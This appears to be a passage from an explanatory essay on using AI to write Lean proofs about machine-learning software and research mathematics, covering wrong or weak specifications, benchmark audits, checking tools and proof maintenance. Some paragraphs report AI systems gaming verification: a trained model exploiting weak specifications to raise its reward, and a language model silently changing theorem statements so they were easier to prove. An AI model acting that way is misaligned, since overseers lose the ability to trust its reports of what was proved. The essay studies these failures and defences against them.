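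Ye and colleagues observed five cases in which an agent replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler and less efficient one. The agents proved all 250 specifications for their own versions but only 201 for the originals. Giving up efficiency for a proof is worthwhile in a program that runs once a day, but it would not be in learning software's matrix multiplication, which dominates training.

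### Formal proofs of research mathematics

AI systems also write formal proofs of new mathematics. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI published the manuscripts on 6 October, with results on 372 problems. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. The three withdrawn papers shared a sign error, and none of them came with Lean code.

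Of 290 theorems with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 for which the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI released the code alongside the papers and never claimed that it proved every main theorem.

Few teams have published what AI-written proofs cost. OpenAI estimates that finding the solutions to ten problems took about $2,000 of computing at its public prices, as quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. The model formalised the arguments afterwards, so the estimate doesn't include the Lean proofs.

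Researchers have begun to use AI in this way for the theory of machine learning. In *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) study tree tensor networks, simplified models that combine their inputs through a tree of multiplications. They prove that if such a network can represent the target exactly, every minimum-norm local minimum of the loss (roughly, one whose parameters are no larger than necessary) is also a global minimum. They chose this theorem and one other, and three AI models wrote and reviewed the Lean proofs.

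The work exposed a gap in the written argument. One step shrinks each connection in the network to the smallest size needed for the target. If the target is zero everywhere, that size is zero, but the definition of a network requires a positive size. Furman and colleagues added a separate argument for this case. They don't report a cost because they didn't keep complete records.

Zhang and colleagues divided the work differently for their library of learning theory, with people designing the proof strategies and AI agents carrying them out. They also found unstated assumptions in standard textbooks. Such discoveries don't depend on AI. Cipollina, Karatarakis and Wiedijk (2025), in *Formalized Hopfield Networks and Boltzmann Machines*, needed about 16,000 lines of Lean for two classical kinds of neural network. They noticed that textbook statements of a convergence theorem for Hopfield networks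 omit the condition that every neuron must keep being selected for updating. If the update order permanently skips a neuron that ought to change, the network never reaches a stable state.

Unlike TorchLean's theorem about backpropagation, these results are about mathematical models rather than programs. But the AI-written proofs show that AI can do the mathematics needed for theorems about machine-learning code.

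### How to prove the wrong thing

If proofs become quick and easy to produce, choosing what to verify matters less. A company that can verify a component overnight can verify both its gradient code and the code that resumes an interrupted run. But each component still needs a specification, and someone has to judge whether it is right. This work can be slow even for experts. Tan reports that a team of mathematicians spent a month translating just the statement of one theorem into Lean for the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to check a result by Peter Scholze.

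Consider a function f that should rescale a gradient v to length 1 without changing its direction. A zero gradient has no direction, so the specification has to exclude it. Here are three attempts, each for every v:

1. v ≠ 0 and ‖f(v)‖ = 1
2. if v ≠ 0, then ‖f(v)‖ = 1
3. if v ≠ 0, then f(v) = v/‖v‖

No program can meet the first, because it is false when v is zero. A program that always returns the same vector of length 1 meets the second. Only the third describes the intended function.

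When a specification demands too much, the proof usually fails, which exposes the mistake. Xena gives the example of a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false and nobody can prove it. Demanding too little is more dangerous because the proof succeeds. Contradictory assumptions also let a proof succeed. If a theorem about a training program assumes that the learning rate is both positive and zero, any conclusion follows, but the theorem is vacuous because it applies to no actual run.

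In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) document how common such mistakes are. They used AI agents to audit CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming problems with human-written specifications, and found errors in 80 of the specifications. CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. Fifteen specifications used "and" in place of "if … then", the same error as in the first attempt above. In 12 others, Lean grouped the parts of a formula differently than the writer intended.

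Trying to prove programs correct revealed only about half of these errors. The agent based on Claude found a flawed specification in 44 problems while attempting a proof. In 34 others, it wrote a program and proved that it met the flawed specification. The benchmark's safeguard could also fail. It required a proof that a program meets the AI's specification exactly when it meets the human one. If no program can meet either specification, this equivalence is trivially true. Sosso and colleagues found two such proofs.

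AI systems can make the problem worse when their reward is a successful proof. Tan trained a model to write verified programs, and its average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the model was often exploiting weak specifications instead of solving the problems. After Tan removed the vulnerable tasks, further training raised the success rate from 9.7% to 31.1%. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler*, a 2026 experience report, describes a more direct version of the problem, in which a language model silently changed theorem statements to make them easier to prove.

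### Checks on the statement

Developers can prevent silent changes to the theorem statement by settling it before the AI starts. For high-risk cases, Lean's reference manual recommends Comparator. A person puts the theorem statement in a separate file, and Comparator builds the AI's proof in an isolated environment, replays it through Lean's kernel, and checks that it proves that statement. It also rejects any axiom that the user hasn't allowed. Furman and colleagues used Comparator, as did EasyProver. The check still depends on the kernel being correct, and Xena notes that the kernel has had a soundness bug, the kind of fault that can let an invalid proof through.

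Comparator doesn't check whether the original statement was right. For AEGIS, Ganguly and colleagues first tested statements on sample inputs to find counterexamples. In Vero, an agent could prove that no program meets a specification, or that several specifications contradict each other. Ye and colleagues used these proofs to find several errors that human reviewers had missed.

These methods are good at finding impossible specifications, but weak specifications pass them all. To find weak ones, developers can make small changes that break a correct program and check whether the broken version still meets the specification. For example, they could reverse the sign of the rescaling function's output. The changed function would still meet the second specification, which would show that the specification doesn't control the output's direction.

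A person still has to read the statement being proved. *EconCSLib* (2026), a project to formalise research in economics and computation, says that someone who knows Lean can do this reasonably quickly. That is plausible for the softplus theorem, which takes one line to state, but less so when the statement depends on long definitions. For example, the company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups. A Xena post reports that the definitions behind the statement take about 5,600 lines, and that its writer had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

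Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) raise a different objection in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*. They argue that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, doesn't follow the written proof that accompanies it. Such a mismatch matters less for software than for a mathematician checking the written argument, because a software user can accept any valid proof of the right theorem. The paper also proves that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. This does affect software, since most specifications begin as prose, and it is a reason to have a person settle what an ambiguous sentence means before an AI system translates it.

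### Frameworks that keep changing

These results leave room to doubt that anyone will keep a large training framework verified. Ye and colleagues point out that changing one function can break proofs throughout a repository. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reports that new versions of the proof assistant Lean also used to break older theorems, so people constantly had to update the libraries until development stabilised.

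Very long AI-written proofs may add to the burden. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had 13 million lines when Xena's writer examined it. An ordinary computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic provided a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. *Lean Census* (2026) finds that AI-generated libraries have longer proofs than human ones and more lemmas that the library uses only once. Nobody has established whether this makes the libraries harder to maintain.

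But AI can also repair proofs. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) tests what happens to proofs when someone reorganises a program without changing what it does. Adding the name of one new helper function fixed 109 of the 139 broken proofs that were suitable for a simple automatic repair. Among proofs of 10 to 30 lines, AI-written ones survived 43% of the changes, compared with 11% for the benchmark's reference proofs. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) describes a system that fixes errors in a compiler and then updates the affected proofs.

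Both studies deal mainly with changes that don't alter the code's purpose. A training framework also gains new features, which need new specifications. For example, a framework might have 1,000 changes a month, 50 of which alter what the code should compute. If AI repairs the proofs after 98% of the other 950, people have to deal with 19 broken proofs and 50 new or revised specifications. Better proof repair would reduce the number of broken proofs, but people would still have to deal with all 50 specifications.

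AI can draft those specifications, but people still have to check them, and how much work that takes depends on the component. The rule that a resumed run must have exactly the state it saved could stay the same for years, even if the list of things to save grows. A new kind of attention layer needs a new description of what it computes. Making proofs easier to write therefore helps most with the parts of learning software whose specifications are short and stable, including some where Amazon's engineers found silent errors.

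### A year in a production framework

Ye and colleagues leave maintenance tasks to future work, and studies of small programs can't measure the work and computing needed to keep a production framework verified. A company could measure this on three components of its training framework: the gradient code, the code that saves and resumes runs, and one frequently changed attention kernel. For a year, it would require an up-to-date proof with every change to these components. Engineers would record the computing used, the hours people spent on specifications and on repairs, and how long each change was delayed. A similar team would maintain tests and reference comparisons for the same components, so the company could compare the resources each team used and the errors it caught.

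The company should also hide mistakes in the specifications, including weak requirements and contradictory assumptions, and count how many the reviewers notice. If keeping the proofs current with AI cost no more than the tests, and reviewers caught nearly all the planted mistakes, proof effort would no longer be scarce for these components. If the engineers spent most of their time on specifications, better provers would help little, and the company should verify the components whose specifications change least. If the reviewers missed many of the planted mistakes, a growing number of proofs would be weak evidence that the framework had become more reliable.
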